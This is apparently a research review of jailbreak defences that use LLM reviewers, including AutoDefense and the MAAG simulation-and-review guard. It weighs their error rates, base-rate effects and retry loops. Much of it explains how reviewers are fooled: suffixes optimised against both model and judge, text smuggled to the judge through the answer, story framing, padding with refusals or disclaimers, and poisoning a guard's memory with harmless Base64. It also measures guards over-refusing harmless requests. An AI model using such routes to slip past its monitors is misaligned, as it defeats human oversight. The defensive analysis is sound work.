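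They also tried a second-level judge. The same model received the original task along with its first verdict and explanation, and could correct any errors it found. Nearly every combination of model and instructions got worse. The F1 scores of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash fell by about 0.01 each, and the smallest models lost the most. This is probably because the second judge had no new evidence, and a model that misjudged a case may misjudge its own reasoning too. Reviewing a simulated answer is different because the draft adds information that the first stage did not have.

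### Dividing the review among agents

Another approach is to split one difficult judgement into easier steps. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDefense*, did this for an output filter. An input agent places the target model's answer in a template with OpenAI's usage policy. Three reviewing agents then work in turn:

1. An intention analyser works out what the answer is meant to achieve.
2. A prompt analyser guesses what plain request could have produced the answer.
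3. A judge decides from these two analyses whether the answer is acceptable.

A coordinator passes messages between the agents, and an output agent either releases the answer or replaces it with a refusal. None of the agents receives the user's prompt, since the jailbreak in it might affect them too. The second step resembles backtranslation, except that the guessed request goes to a judge instead of the target model.

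Zeng and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 with 390 forbidden questions, each combined with a jailbreak that banned the usual refusal phrases and dictated how the answer should begin. Without a defence, 55.7% of the attacks succeeded. Three agents running on Llama 2 13B reduced this to 7.95%, about a seventh of the undefended rate. A single agent that performed all the steps in one response did almost as well, at 9.44%.

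The choice of reviewing model mattered more than the number of agents. The false-positive rates below come from 1,000 ordinary requests and their answers.

| Reviewing model | Attack success, one agent | Attack success, three agents | False positives, one agent | False positives, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.4% | 14.0% | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 10.9% | 3.1% | 17.2% | 37.3% |
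| Llama 2 13B | 9.4% | 8.0% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.7% | 6.1% | 3.0% | 13.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 13.3% | 22.3% | 37.8% | 2.4% |

Splitting the work made GPT-3.5 and Vicuna 7B more lenient and the smallest and largest Llama 2 models stricter, so each of the four made fewer errors of one kind and more of the other. Of the nine models that Zeng and colleagues tried, only Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 33B improved on both measures. An operator could often get a similar trade-off with less computation by rewording a single reviewer's instructions.

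Adding a different kind of reviewer was more useful. Zeng and colleagues added Llama Guard to the Llama 2 7B system as a fourth agent, to judge the answer together with the guessed requests. False positives fell from 37.3% to 6.8%, though attack success rose from 3.1% to 11.1%. The four-agent system let through about as many attacks as a single Llama 2 7B agent and stopped far fewer harmless answers.

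### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Zeng and colleagues' harmless requests included writing feedback for an employee. A reviewer that stops 7% of those requests would probably stop a larger share of honest questions about medicines, crime or computer security, where honest and dishonest requests look alike.

Results from 2026 suggest that over-refusal remains a serious problem for reviewers that apply custom rules. Feng and colleagues report that DynaGuard-8B caught 73% of the violations in their test, and that 62% of the records it flagged were violations. These figures and its accuracy imply that it also flagged about 45% of the records that broke no rule. The smaller DynaGuard-4B flagged about 31% of them. Many of these acceptable records were deliberately made to differ from a violation only in a permission or an outcome, so the rate on everyday traffic should be lower.

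XSTest is a more direct test of alarming but innocent wording. The scores in Kazemi Rad and colleagues' comparison are fairly high, but we can't tell from an F1 score of 90 how many safe questions the reviewer would have refused.

Reviewer models sometimes return no verdict on harmful content. Biskupski and Kleber found that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes declined to judge such content, and they had to exclude three OpenAI models because content filters blocked the material before the models could assess it. If a pipeline treats a missing verdict as a violation, it may block a historian's question simply because the answer describes violence. If it ignores the missing verdict, the worst drafts may be the ones that escape review.

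### One attack in ten thousand requests

The rarer attacks are, the smaller the share of alarms that are right. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. A reviewer with a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 1% catches 85 attacks. It also blocks 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, or 9,999. Its precision is

85 ÷ (85 + 9,999) = 0.8%,

so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is right. For half the alarms to be right, the reviewer could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 11,800.

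None of the reviewers above has been shown to have such a low rate. Biskupski and Kleber's sets held similar numbers of acceptable and unacceptable items, so if GPT-4o's precision and recall on them were both 0.96, its false-positive rate was about 4%. At that rate, it would block about 40,000 harmless requests in this example while catching 96 attacks.

Sending only suspicious prompts to the reviewer can help a great deal. OpenAI does this for subjects such as biology and self-harm, using small, fast classifiers with high recall to choose what its slower reasoning model examines. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and the first classifier flags 95% of attacks and 2% of harmless requests. Out of a million prompts, the reviewer then receives 95 attacks and 19,998 harmless requests, so about one in 212 is an attack. If the system blocks a prompt only when both stages flag it, the result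 depends on how well the reviewer handles the harmless prompts the classifier flagged.

| Arrangement | Attacks caught | Harmless requests blocked | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer judges everything | 85 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| Suspicious prompts only; reviewer wrongly flags 1% of them | 81 | 200 | 29% |
| Suspicious prompts only; reviewer wrongly flags 10% of them | 81 | 2,000 | 3.9% |
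| Suspicious prompts only; reviewer wrongly flags 50% of them | 81 | 9,999 | 0.8% |

The second row assumes that suspicious prompts are no harder for the reviewer than others. That is optimistic, because the classifier may flag a harmless question about poisonous plants for the same reason that the reviewer would block it. In the last row, the classifier flags every harmless request that the reviewer would have blocked, so the first stage reduces the reviewer's work but not the number of harmless requests blocked.

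The gain therefore depends on the two stages making different mistakes. A simulated answer could help here because the classifier reacts to the wording of the question about plants, while the reviewer can see that the draft only explains which plants to keep away from children. The drawback is slightly lower recall, since the reviewer never receives the five attacks that the classifier missed.

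## What can mislead the reviewer

Reviewers make more mistakes on answers to jailbreaks than on ordinary text. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses a group of judge models to score such answers. The best group tested passed 16.4% of hazardous answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as hazardous. Trained human annotators also found these answers harder to assess than answers to plain requests.

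The fourth premise is that the attacker cannot easily mislead the reviewer. There are three routes by which he can try:

- The prompt. If the reviewer reads it, the attacker can include text meant for the reviewer.
- The simulated answer. The attacker doesn't write it, but his prompt influences its wording and format.
- Feedback. The attacker sees whether the system answers or refuses, and can change his next prompt accordingly.

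### One suffix against two models

Brown and colleagues found that their reviewer caught nearly every attack aimed only at the answering model. They then optimised suffixes to make the answering model comply and the reviewer call the exchange safe. The table gives results for 100 harmful requests. Vicuna wrote the answers, except in the Llama 2 rows, where Llama 2 appears to have both answered and reviewed. There was no separate simulator.

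| Reviewer | What it read | Attack success without the reviewer | Attack success with the reviewer | Successful attacks the reviewer missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Prompt | 81% | 57% | 70% |
| Vicuna | Prompt and answer | 43% | 21% | 49% |
| Llama 2 | Prompt | 27% | 27% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | Prompt and answer | 28% | 15% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | Prompt and answer | 43% | 10% | 23% |

The fall from 57% to 21% exaggerates how much Vicuna gained from reading the answer. Each condition had its own suffix, and the suffix used against the reviewer that read both texts was also worse at making Vicuna comply. The last column separates the two effects and shows a smaller fall, from 70% to 49%.

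The 10% for GPT-4 calls for similar caution. The 43% in its row matches the figure for Vicuna, which suggests that the researchers reused the suffix they had optimised against Vicuna. If so, the result measures how well that attack transferred to GPT-4, and an attack optimised against GPT-4 itself might succeed more often.

With Vicuna, seeing the answer as well as the prompt helped the reviewer catch suffixes produced in other ways, but by an unpredictable amount. One kind of suffix got through 59% of the time when the reviewer read only the prompt and 49% when it read both. For another, the rates were 18% and 2%.

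All these rates are below the 95% that a suffix achieved against Vicuna with no reviewer. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. They also counted any answer without refusal words as harmful, so some successes may have been useless to an attacker.

In a pipeline with a separate simulator, a single jailbreak prompt has to get the response it needs from the simulator, the reviewer and the target model. That should make the attack harder, unless the simulator is too weak to draft the harmful answer.

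### Hiding the prompt

AutoDefense (Zeng et al.) keeps the prompt from the reviewer, but this may not help if the attacker can get their own words into the answer.

Brown and colleagues tested prompts that led the answering model to include text aimed at the reviewer. With Vicuna in both roles, 67% of attacks succeeded both without a reviewer and with one that read only the answer. With Llama 2 in both roles, the reviewer reduced the rate only from 23% to 21%.

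Showing the reviewer the prompt as well as the answer cut the attack's success rate from 80% to 21% for Vicuna and from 48% to 6% for Llama 2. Hiding the prompt had removed evidence of what the user wanted, while the attacker's text could still reach the reviewer through the answer. The attack was unreliable, though. When the reviewer read only the answer, Llama 2 included the attacker's text in its answer just 29% of the time, compared with 82% for Vicuna.

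The reviewer must therefore either be exposed to the attacker's prompt or judge the answer without context. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of safety judges on Chinese text, argues for reading the prompt and answer together. For example, a prompt can look like a routine translation task while the translated text breaks the policy.

A reviewer may gain less from seeing the prompt than a careful person would. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general and specialist judges. The judges could learn from new information, but they rarely changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with what they already treated as safe.

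Context can also influence a verdict when it shouldn't. In *Context Over Content* (2026), researchers told judges the consequences of their verdicts, and the judges became more lenient. One judge, DeepSeek-R1, writes out its reasoning before it answers. The consequences never appeared in that reasoning across 4,560 judgements, so a developer who inspected it would have found no sign of manipulation.

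One compromise is to use two reviewers, one that reads only the answer and one that reads both the prompt and the answer, and to block the prompt if either flags it. An attack then has to mislead both, but the pair also blocks more harmless prompts. If each reviewer wrongly flags 2% of harmless prompts, and their mistakes are independent, together they flag about 4%.

A separate model could also restate the draft in plain words before the review. This would probably disrupt a suffix that depends on an exact string of characters. But it could lose the detail that made the draft dangerous, and the restating model would itself be open to attack.

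### Stories, apologies and padding

An attacker can affect a reviewer without an unreadable suffix. A prompt that asks for a story will usually produce a draft written as a story, and some judges miss more harm in stories.

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) measured this with four specialist safety judges and 100 answers, half of them harmful. A language model rewrote the answers in new styles without changing their meaning, and human labels for the new versions almost exactly matched those for the originals. In a separate test, the researchers placed long refusals before and after the unchanged answers. The table gives the share of harmful answers that each judge passed as safe.

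| Judge | Original answer | Rewritten as a story | Refusals added before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |

With only 50 harmful answers, each one accounts for two percentage points, so small differences mean little, but some differences were large. WildGuard was the best judge of the original answers, yet it missed all the harmful ones when refusals surrounded them. The HarmBench classifier withstood that test but missed 94% of the harmful answers when the researchers added a much longer harmless passage at the end.

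Instructions to the judge placed inside the answer had almost no effect on these four. But they caused Selene Mini, a general-purpose judge with 8 billion parameters, to pass 90% of the harmful answers, up from 6%, and to flag 90% of the harmless ones.

An apology can change which answer a judge rates as safer. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 models as judges, including on pairs of answers that were identical except that one began with an apology. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version by a net 97 percentage points, Command R preferred the other version by 49 points, and the larger Command R Plus was almost unaffected. Apologies seem to matter because models usually apologise when they refuse, so a judge can learn to associate an apology with a safe answer.

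The effect was much smaller when the judges compared answers from different models. Adding an apology to one model's answers then changed its share of wins by at most 15 percentage points. A reviewer in a jailbreak defence judges one draft at a time, so neither figure measures how many attacks it would miss.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, study a task closer to the reviewer's. They added fixed sentences before or after each of 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals, then asked eight judges for a verdict on each. The original text stayed the same, so a changed verdict should be a mistake. Two people checked 100 of the changed verdicts and confirmed 90 as mistakes. The other ten came from wrong labels in the source data.

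GPT-4o mini was the most vulnerable language model. Adding a short refusal followed by a claim that the rest was hypothetical changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Llama Guard 4 was vulnerable to a different addition, a claim that the material was for a university course, which changed 12.3% of its correct verdicts. No addition changed more than 1.2% of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's correct verdicts, which is less than the 1.5% of cases where it gave different verdicts on identical text.

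GPT-4o mini's result matters for MAAG, which uses that model as its reviewer. MAAG's instructions tell the reviewer to mark dangerous content wrong even after a refusal, but GPT-4o mini made the mistake despite a similar warning in Zhou and colleagues' instructions.

The refusal misled GPT-4o mini on 46% of harmful answers about disinformation and 44% of those about sexual content, but on none of the 17 about malware. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a framing sentence blends into prose more easily than into code. The answers came from old models and about 60% stopped mid-sentence, so the rates may differ for a current simulator's drafts.

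In *Who Judges the Judges?*, all seven judges missed more harm when the answer was an acrostic, a text in which the first letters of the lines spell out a message. When prompts asked a model to join pieces of text, the median judge flagged 42% of the safe answers as harmful.

### Which remedies worked

The most effective remedy in these experiments, and the cheapest, was to give GPT-4o mini shorter instructions that told it to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and look only for specific, usable harmful content. This reduced the share of verdicts that the refusal changed from 19.9% to 1.7%. Zhou and colleagues wrote their nine additions by hand, so an attacker might find others that work against the new instructions.

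Asking the same judge again helped very little. Taking the majority of three verdicts reduced GPT-4o mini's error rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Llama Guard 4 repeated its mistakes even more consistently. The university claim misled it on a single attempt for 12.3% of harmful answers, and on all three attempts for 11.9%.

Combining different judges can make a review less sensitive to superficial changes. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried three groups of judges, and the best consisted of three models chosen partly for their opposite biases. Superficial changes affected this group much less than most single judges, though apologies and the order of the answers still had some effect.

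### Judges that fail together

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful drafts, and the system blocks a draft if either objects. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 1% of drafts. More generally, if each misses a share *m* and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the share that both miss is

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

With a correlation of 0.5, it rises to 5.5%. The second reviewer then removes less than half of the first one's mistakes.

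*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives reason to expect a substantial correlation. It compares four safety judges with human labels on 6,642 answers from attacked models. An earlier judge had marked all of them harmful, but people agreed about only 1,437, or 22%. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the four judges did little better than chance.

That doesn't mean judges guess at random on all traffic, because the earlier judge had removed the obvious refusals and left the cases most likely to confuse another judge. But an operator who sends only flagged material to a second reviewer selects cases in a similar way, so the reviewer's accuracy on ordinary text may be a poor guide to its accuracy on flagged material.

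The judges also tended to misjudge the same answers. Three judges were right in 51% to 59% of all cases, but in only 17% to 30% of the cases that every other judge got wrong. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

Giving the judges more evidence may help more than adding judges. *JuryProbe* (2026) studies panels of judges that check factual claims rather than safety. One panel wrongly accepted 44 of 190 claims, 21 of them unanimously. Checking every accepted claim against the abstract of a scientific paper reduced the number wrongly accepted to 2. A simulated answer might help a reviewer in a similar way, although an attacker can influence it, unlike a published abstract.

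### When the simulator and reviewer are the same model

A model that both writes and reviews the answer, as in MAAG, might judge its own writing too kindly or miss the same harm in review that it missed when writing.

The evidence for favouritism is mixed. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, judges were somewhat less likely to call an answer unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family. The analysis allowed for differences in the judges' strictness and in the quality of the answering models.

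*MHSafeEval* (2026), which covers mental-health conversations, finds no sign that judges favour replies from their own model family. GPT-4o mini and a Gemini judge agreed on whether a reply was harmful for 60.3% of replies from GPT-3.5 and 61.9% of those from Gemini 2.5. This is a weak test, because if both judges favoured their own family to the same degree, they would disagree about equally often on both sets.

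On general writing tasks, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) finds that 8 of 20 models favoured their own text, 9 disfavoured it and 3 showed almost no bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes much of the apparent favouritism to judges' uncertainty about hard cases, though some remains after correcting for this. Where favouritism occurs, it may depend on a model recognising its own style. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.63 between self-recognition and self-preference when the preference was harmful, and proposes small changes to the text to hide its source.

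Shared mistakes may be a larger problem than favouritism. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors if they share a developer or architecture, or if they are both accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. A reviewer from a different developer should therefore help, but perhaps less as leading models improve.

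Using the same model to answer and review can still work, because a model tricked into complying can often recognise the exchange as harmful when it reviews it. The risk is greater when the request is ambiguous, because a model that misunderstands the danger when answering will probably misunderstand it when reviewing too.

### What the attacker learns from a refusal

Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker can infer the reviewer's verdict from whether the system answers. Their system had one answering model and one reviewer. In a simulation pipeline, the attacker learns less from a refusal with fixed wording, because the simulator, the reviewer or the target model could have caused it.

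An attacker who submits many prompts to a defended chatbot will collect the cases where the reviewer wrongly approves a harmful answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* shows how repeated sampling collects the opposite error, where a judge labels harmless answers as harmful. One of its attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request and keeps an answer that the judge labels harmful. Many of these apparent successes were harmless. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate and the lowest after correction for the judge's errors.

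A reviewer can also give different verdicts on the same text, so it is worth submitting the same prompt twice. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts on identical text changed 6.8% of the time, even with random sampling turned off.

### How retries add up

The retry loop in the first version of MAAG by itself gives the reviewer repeated chances to make a mistake. If the reviewer wrongly accepts 5% of bad drafts, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of five bad drafts is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. For twenty drafts it is 64%. If the simulator kept writing harmful drafts and the loop had no limit, the reviewer would eventually approve one.

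Usually the simulator would refuse at some point, and the loop would end correctly. Let *h* be the chance that each draft is harmful and *e* the chance, again 5%, that the reviewer wrongly accepts a harmful draft. Assume that all the other drafts are refusals, which the reviewer always approves. The loop then ends with a harmful draft with probability

*he* ÷ (*he* + 1 − *h*).

| Chance that each draft is harmful | Reviewer wrongly approves the first draft | Unlimited loop ends with a harmful draft |
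|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 31% |
| 100% | 5% | 100% |

Retries matter most when a jailbreak strongly influences the simulator or when the simulator has no safety training. They make little difference if the simulator refuses after the first criticism.

The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If a reviewer always approved the drafts for 5% of attacks and always rejected the rest, five drafts would still give a 5% chance of a wrong approval. The repeated verdicts that Zhou and colleagues collected suggest that many errors persist. But their judges reread the same text each time, while MAAG's simulator writes a new draft, which gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake.

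The reviewer's feedback could make later drafts harder to judge, because the simulator reads the explanation and may remove the flagged phrases while leaving the harm intact. If this raised the reviewer's error rate from 5% on the first draft to 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% on the next four, the chance of a wrong approval within five drafts would be 56%.

A limit on retries reduces the risk, provided the system treats any prompt that reaches the limit as an attack. If the reviewer wrongly approves 5% of harmful drafts and the simulator always writes harmful drafts, a limit of two gives a 9.8% chance of a wrong approval, compared with 23% for a limit of five.

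Keeping the reviewer's verdict on the first draft helps more, because the chance of a wrong approval then stays at 5% per submission. The difference grows when the attacker resubmits the prompt. Over ten submissions with independent errors, the attacker gets at least one wrong approval 40% of the time if the system keeps the first verdict, and 92% of the time if it allows five drafts per submission.

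Keeping the reviewer's first verdict makes wrong rejections final too. Suppose the reviewer rejects 5% of good answers to harmless prompts and misses 5% of attacks. If its errors are independent, allowing a second draft and blocking only when the reviewer rejects both would reduce the share of harmless prompts blocked from 5% to 0.25%, but raise the share of attacks missed from 5% to 9.8%. An operator could instead send a rejected first draft to a different reviewer. This gives an honest user a second chance without letting the simulator change the answer under review.

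## How the defence fares against attacks it has not seen

Leng and colleagues built MAAG because they think existing guards adapt poorly to new attacks. The fifth premise is that their kind of guard adapts better. An attack can be new to a guard in three senses:

- New wording: the guard has met the method but not this prompt. It might know role-play attacks that ask for malware and then receive one that asks for a weapon.
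- New family: the guard has never met the method. It might know only role-play and then receive its first request in Base64.
- Adapted attack: the attacker searches for prompts that get past this particular defence.

Researchers can test the defence against new wordings with a fixed set of prompts. They can test it against a new family of attacks in the same way if they keep every example of that family out of the guard's training and memory. To test it against adapted attacks, they have to run those attacks against the complete defended system.

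### MAAG's scores

Leng and colleagues produced 850 prompts with each of six attacks for each of five target models. The table gives the percentage of prompts that MAAG flagged.

| Target model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DrAttack | Base64 | Zulu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 98 | 95 | 93 | 86 | 95 | 92 | 93 |
| Vicuna 7B | 96 | 94 | 88 | 84 | 91 | 19 | 79 |
| Vicuna 13B | 99 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 91 | 65 | 92 |
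| Llama 2 7B | 99 | 98 | 76 | 65 | 60 | 19 | 70 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98 | 96 | 78 | 96 | 100 | 32 | 83 |

MAAG averaged 83% over all 30 results, against 61% for Llama Guard on the same attacks. But Llama Guard caught more Zulu prompts than MAAG on three of the five target models, and a simple perplexity filter caught 95% of Base64 prompts on every model.

Leng and colleagues made these prompts with the target models, not against MAAG, so the results don't cover attacks adapted to MAAG. They may not cover new attack families either, because the paper doesn't specify what the memory held at the start. If it already held other GCG prompts, for example, the GCG column shows only how MAAG handled new wordings of a known attack.

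### Accuracy on a set with no harmless prompts

The paper calls the figures in the table accuracy and gives an F1 score beside each. Let TP be the number of attacks flagged, FN the attacks missed, FP the harmless prompts flagged and TN the harmless prompts passed. Then

accuracy = (TP + TN) ÷ (TP + TN + FP + FN)

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN).

If a test set holds only attacks, FP and TN are both zero. Accuracy *A* is then TP ÷ (TP + FN), which is recall, and the F1 score follows from it:

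F1 = 2*A* ÷ (1 + *A*).

If A is accuracy, the formula F1 = 2A/(1 + A) gives an F1 of 0.75 for an accuracy of 0.60, and 0.32 for 0.19. All 30 of MAAG's accuracy and F1 pairs fit this formula, allowing for rounding. When a guard makes some errors, the formula holds exactly only if the guard correctly passes no harmless prompts, because each one it passes raises accuracy and leaves F1 unchanged. The test sets therefore almost certainly contained no harmless prompts, and a guard that flagged everything would have scored 1.00 on both measures in every test.

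The other guards' scores mostly support this reading. Several guards have an accuracy of 0.00 on some attacks, which on a mixed set would require missing every attack and flagging every harmless prompt. But many of the perplexity filter's F1 scores, and some of those for Phute and colleagues' Self-Examination method, are lower than the formula gives. Leng and colleagues may have calculated those scores differently.

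The 98% accuracy and 96% F1 in the abstract can't come from a test set that contains only attacks, because F1 on such a set is never lower than accuracy. The paper's averages also slightly overstate the detection rate, apparently because they combine accuracy with F1. The average given for Llama 3 is 85%, but its average recall is 83%.

Leng and colleagues claim an average detection accuracy of 94% for IMAG, the revised system, which is 11 points above the first version's average recall. The revision also changed which prompts go through simulation, so the increase doesn't show that simulation itself improved. If "accuracy" still means recall, the new figure should also be reported with a false-positive rate.

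### The tests with harmless prompts

Leng and colleagues tested MAAG on sets that mix harmful and harmless prompts, using JailbreakBench, XSTest and a collection of jailbreaks written by real users. They list between 100 and 200 harmless prompts for each set. In their discussion, they describe false positives as negligible without giving a rate.

This is encouraging because it shows that MAAG doesn't flag everything, but the samples are too small to show that it would be usable on ordinary traffic. If a guard wrongly flags none of 200 harmless prompts, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which would mean blocking about 15,000 of every million harmless requests.

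Leng and colleagues report that MAAG was about 85% accurate on the real users' jailbreaks it had not seen, and that fixed guards missed more than 20%. If the 85% is recall, MAAG missed about 15%, which may be only a modest improvement. If it is accuracy over the whole set, it is poor, because the set is listed as having 2,100 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones, and flagging every prompt would be 91% accurate.

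None of these sets shows what happens to harmless requests in Zulu or Base64. A guard could catch attacks in Zulu by treating all Zulu as suspicious, but it would then refuse a Zulu speaker who asked for a recipe.

### A baseline that reads the real answer

Self-Examination is the compared guard most similar to MAAG's second stage, because it reads a finished answer. It flagged none of the attacks on Vicuna 13B and only 20% to 32% of those on Llama 2.

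Part of the gap may be because Self-Examination had a weaker reviewer. MAAG used GPT-4o mini, but Leng and colleagues don't name the model they used for Self-Examination. They describe it as another instance of a language model, and their comparison of the defences lists it as needing a third-party model. Self-Examination's score of zero on Vicuna 13B is hard to explain if the reviewer was capable, since Vicuna has little safety training and probably complied with many of the attacks. In Phute and colleagues' own, easier test, GPT-3.5 missed only one harmful answer.

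The scoring also put Self-Examination at a disadvantage. When Llama 2 refuses an attack, its answer is harmless, so Self-Examination is right not to flag it. But if the test counts every unflagged attack prompt as a miss, it marks that correct decision as an error. The low score on Llama 2 therefore doesn't measure how much harmful text reached the user.

A fairer comparison would have GPT-4o mini read the target model's real answer, and would count only the harmful answers that got through. Without that comparison, the results can't show whether a simulated answer is better evidence than a real one.

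### Which stage does the work

Leng and colleagues tested the stages separately with Llama 2 as the target. The table gives the percentage of attacks caught. GPT-4o mini was both simulator and reviewer in every column except the last, which used GPT-4 for both.

| Attack | Memory matching alone | Simulation and review alone | Full system | Simulation and review with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 76 | 93 | 99 | 97 |
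| AutoDAN | 95 | 96 | 98 | 96 |
| PAIR | 72 | 57 | 76 | 70 |
| DrAttack | 55 | 75 | 65 | 76 |
| Base64 | 0 | 88 | 60 | 97 |
| Zulu | 3 | 16 | 19 | 34 |
| Average | 50 | 71 | 70 | 78 |

Average recall was 50% with memory matching alone, 71% with simulation and review alone, and 70% with both. Leng and colleagues conclude that both stages are indispensable, but these figures support that only for simulation and review. Using a stronger model did more for average recall than adding the memory.

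The effect of memory matching varied between attacks, which the averages don't show. It helped with PAIR, where recall rose from 57% to 76%, and did the most harm with Base64. On its own, it labelled every Base64 prompt harmless. When the simulator and reviewer were given that label, they caught about 240 fewer of the 850 attacks than they did without it.

The system could have avoided this by running the stages independently and blocking any prompt that either one flagged. It would then have caught at least as many attacks as the better stage in each row, for an average of at least 73%, but it would also have blocked more harmless prompts.

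Memory matching may be more useful with other target models. The Zulu prompts were probably much the same for all five targets, since translating a request doesn't require the target model. GPT-4o mini caught only 16% of them on its own, but the full system caught 92% with Mistral as the target. Most of that gain presumably came from comparing Mistral's hidden states. The similarities it found could reflect harmful content or just the unusual language, and testing the system on harmless Zulu prompts would show which.

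The experiment also does not show how much of the gain comes from the simulated answer, because removing simulation removed GPT-4o mini from the system too. To separate the two effects, Leng and colleagues would have needed to test a version in which GPT-4o mini judged the prompt without seeing a simulated answer.

### Learning from past attacks

A guard with a memory can respond to a new family of attacks without retraining, by comparing later prompts with the first few examples it recognised. Leng and colleagues report that MAAG's detection improved over ten rounds of attacks and stayed flat when they turned off memory updates. They don't say whether later rounds used new prompts. If prompts were repeated, some of the improvement came from recognising them again.

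*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* describes a clearer test. Its system starts each attack family with an empty memory and receives the prompts one at a time. When an attack succeeds, the system writes a rule describing the attack's format, such as a story nested inside other stories, but not its harmful topic. The first few prompts therefore test the defence against an unfamiliar family, before the test shifts to new wordings of that family.

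The table shows attack success rates on Qwen2.5 7B, an open model. DeepInception nests stories inside one another, CodeChameleon encrypts a request and supplies the code to decrypt it, and FlipAttack reverses text. AegisLLM, like AutoDefense, is a multi-agent defence that does not learn from earlier attacks.

| Attack | No defence | AutoDefense | AegisLLM | Rule memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 14.6% | 8.3% | 1% | 3.5% |
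| CodeChameleon | 57.0% | 18.3% | 4% | 1.4% |
| ReNeLLM | 27.0% | 10.2% | 2% | 1.1% |
| FlipAttack | 30.4% | 18.0% | 1% | 0.4% |

On another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero after the first batch of 20 prompts. A single rule about the format seems to work across many harmful topics. But AegisLLM did almost as well on Qwen2.5 without memory, so learning isn't the only way to reach such low rates. The defence started each attack family with an empty memory, so the experiment doesn't show whether rules learned from one family help against another.

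The paper reports several attack success rates of 0.1% on Gemini, but its test collection has 520 prompts, so even one success would give a rate of 0.19%. The reported figures may be averages over several runs.

*Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between attack families more directly. Its guard judges a prompt using relevant entries from a memory, without drafting an answer. Each entry describes an attack strategy and gives conditions for blocking a request and for allowing a harmless one that looks similar. Using an entry on persuasion, the guard might block a "research" request for details of making a weapon but allow a request for ideas on defensive safety measures.

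Choi and colleagues' F1 score is also more informative than MAAG's. It is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts allowed, so a guard that refuses everything scores zero. When the guard used a memory built from one attack to defend against others, it retained 87% to 88% F1. In 12 other tests, they left an attack out of the initial memory and let the system learn while that attack was in progress. Learning improved F1 in 11 of them, by up to 13.4 points on ordinary harmful requests and 32.2 points on requests to tool-using agents.

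These are good results on new families, but the learning procedure uses information that a live guard lacks. It receives each harmful prompt with a harmless counterpart, and uses the correct label for each to identify the guard's mistakes. An operator would have to obtain those counterparts and labels. MAAG avoids this work by treating its reviewer's decisions as correct.

*Retrieval-Augmented Defense* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a database of known attacks. The guard retrieves examples related to a new prompt and uses them to infer the underlying request and the jailbreak strategy. An operator can add a newly discovered strategy without retraining, and can adjust the balance between blocking attacks and refusing harmless requests. Yang and colleagues report that the method made PAIR and the persuasion-based attack PAP substantially less effective while rejecting few harmless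 requests. For a new family of attacks, though, the method's main advantage begins once somebody has found the attack and added it to the database.

### When the memory is wrong

A few wrong verdicts stored in MAAG's memory can change how it labels an attack. Suppose an attack prompt has a similarity of 0.90 to the attack average and 0.70 to each of its five nearest harmless states, which all point in the same direction. MAAG's first stage correctly labels it an attack, but the reviewer wrongly clears it. MAAG then promotes the prompt's hidden state to the harmless collection, where it replaces one of the five nearest states.

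If the attacker submits the same prompt again, its similarity to the harmless average is now

(1 + 4 × 0.70) ÷ √(1² + 4² + 2 × 1 × 4 × 0.70) = 0.80.

The first stage still labels the prompt an attack. After two wrong entries the similarity is 0.89, and after three it is 0.95, so the label changes to "harmless". The reviewer in the first version could still catch the prompt, but IMAG might release it without a review.

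An attacker might get past MAAG even if the reviewer makes no mistakes. He could first send many harmless requests in Base64, which MAAG would correctly store as harmless. If the hidden states depend more on format than on topic, a later harmful request in Base64 would closely resemble the stored ones. MAAG's short-term memory would not prevent this if harmless Base64 requests count as high-quality examples.

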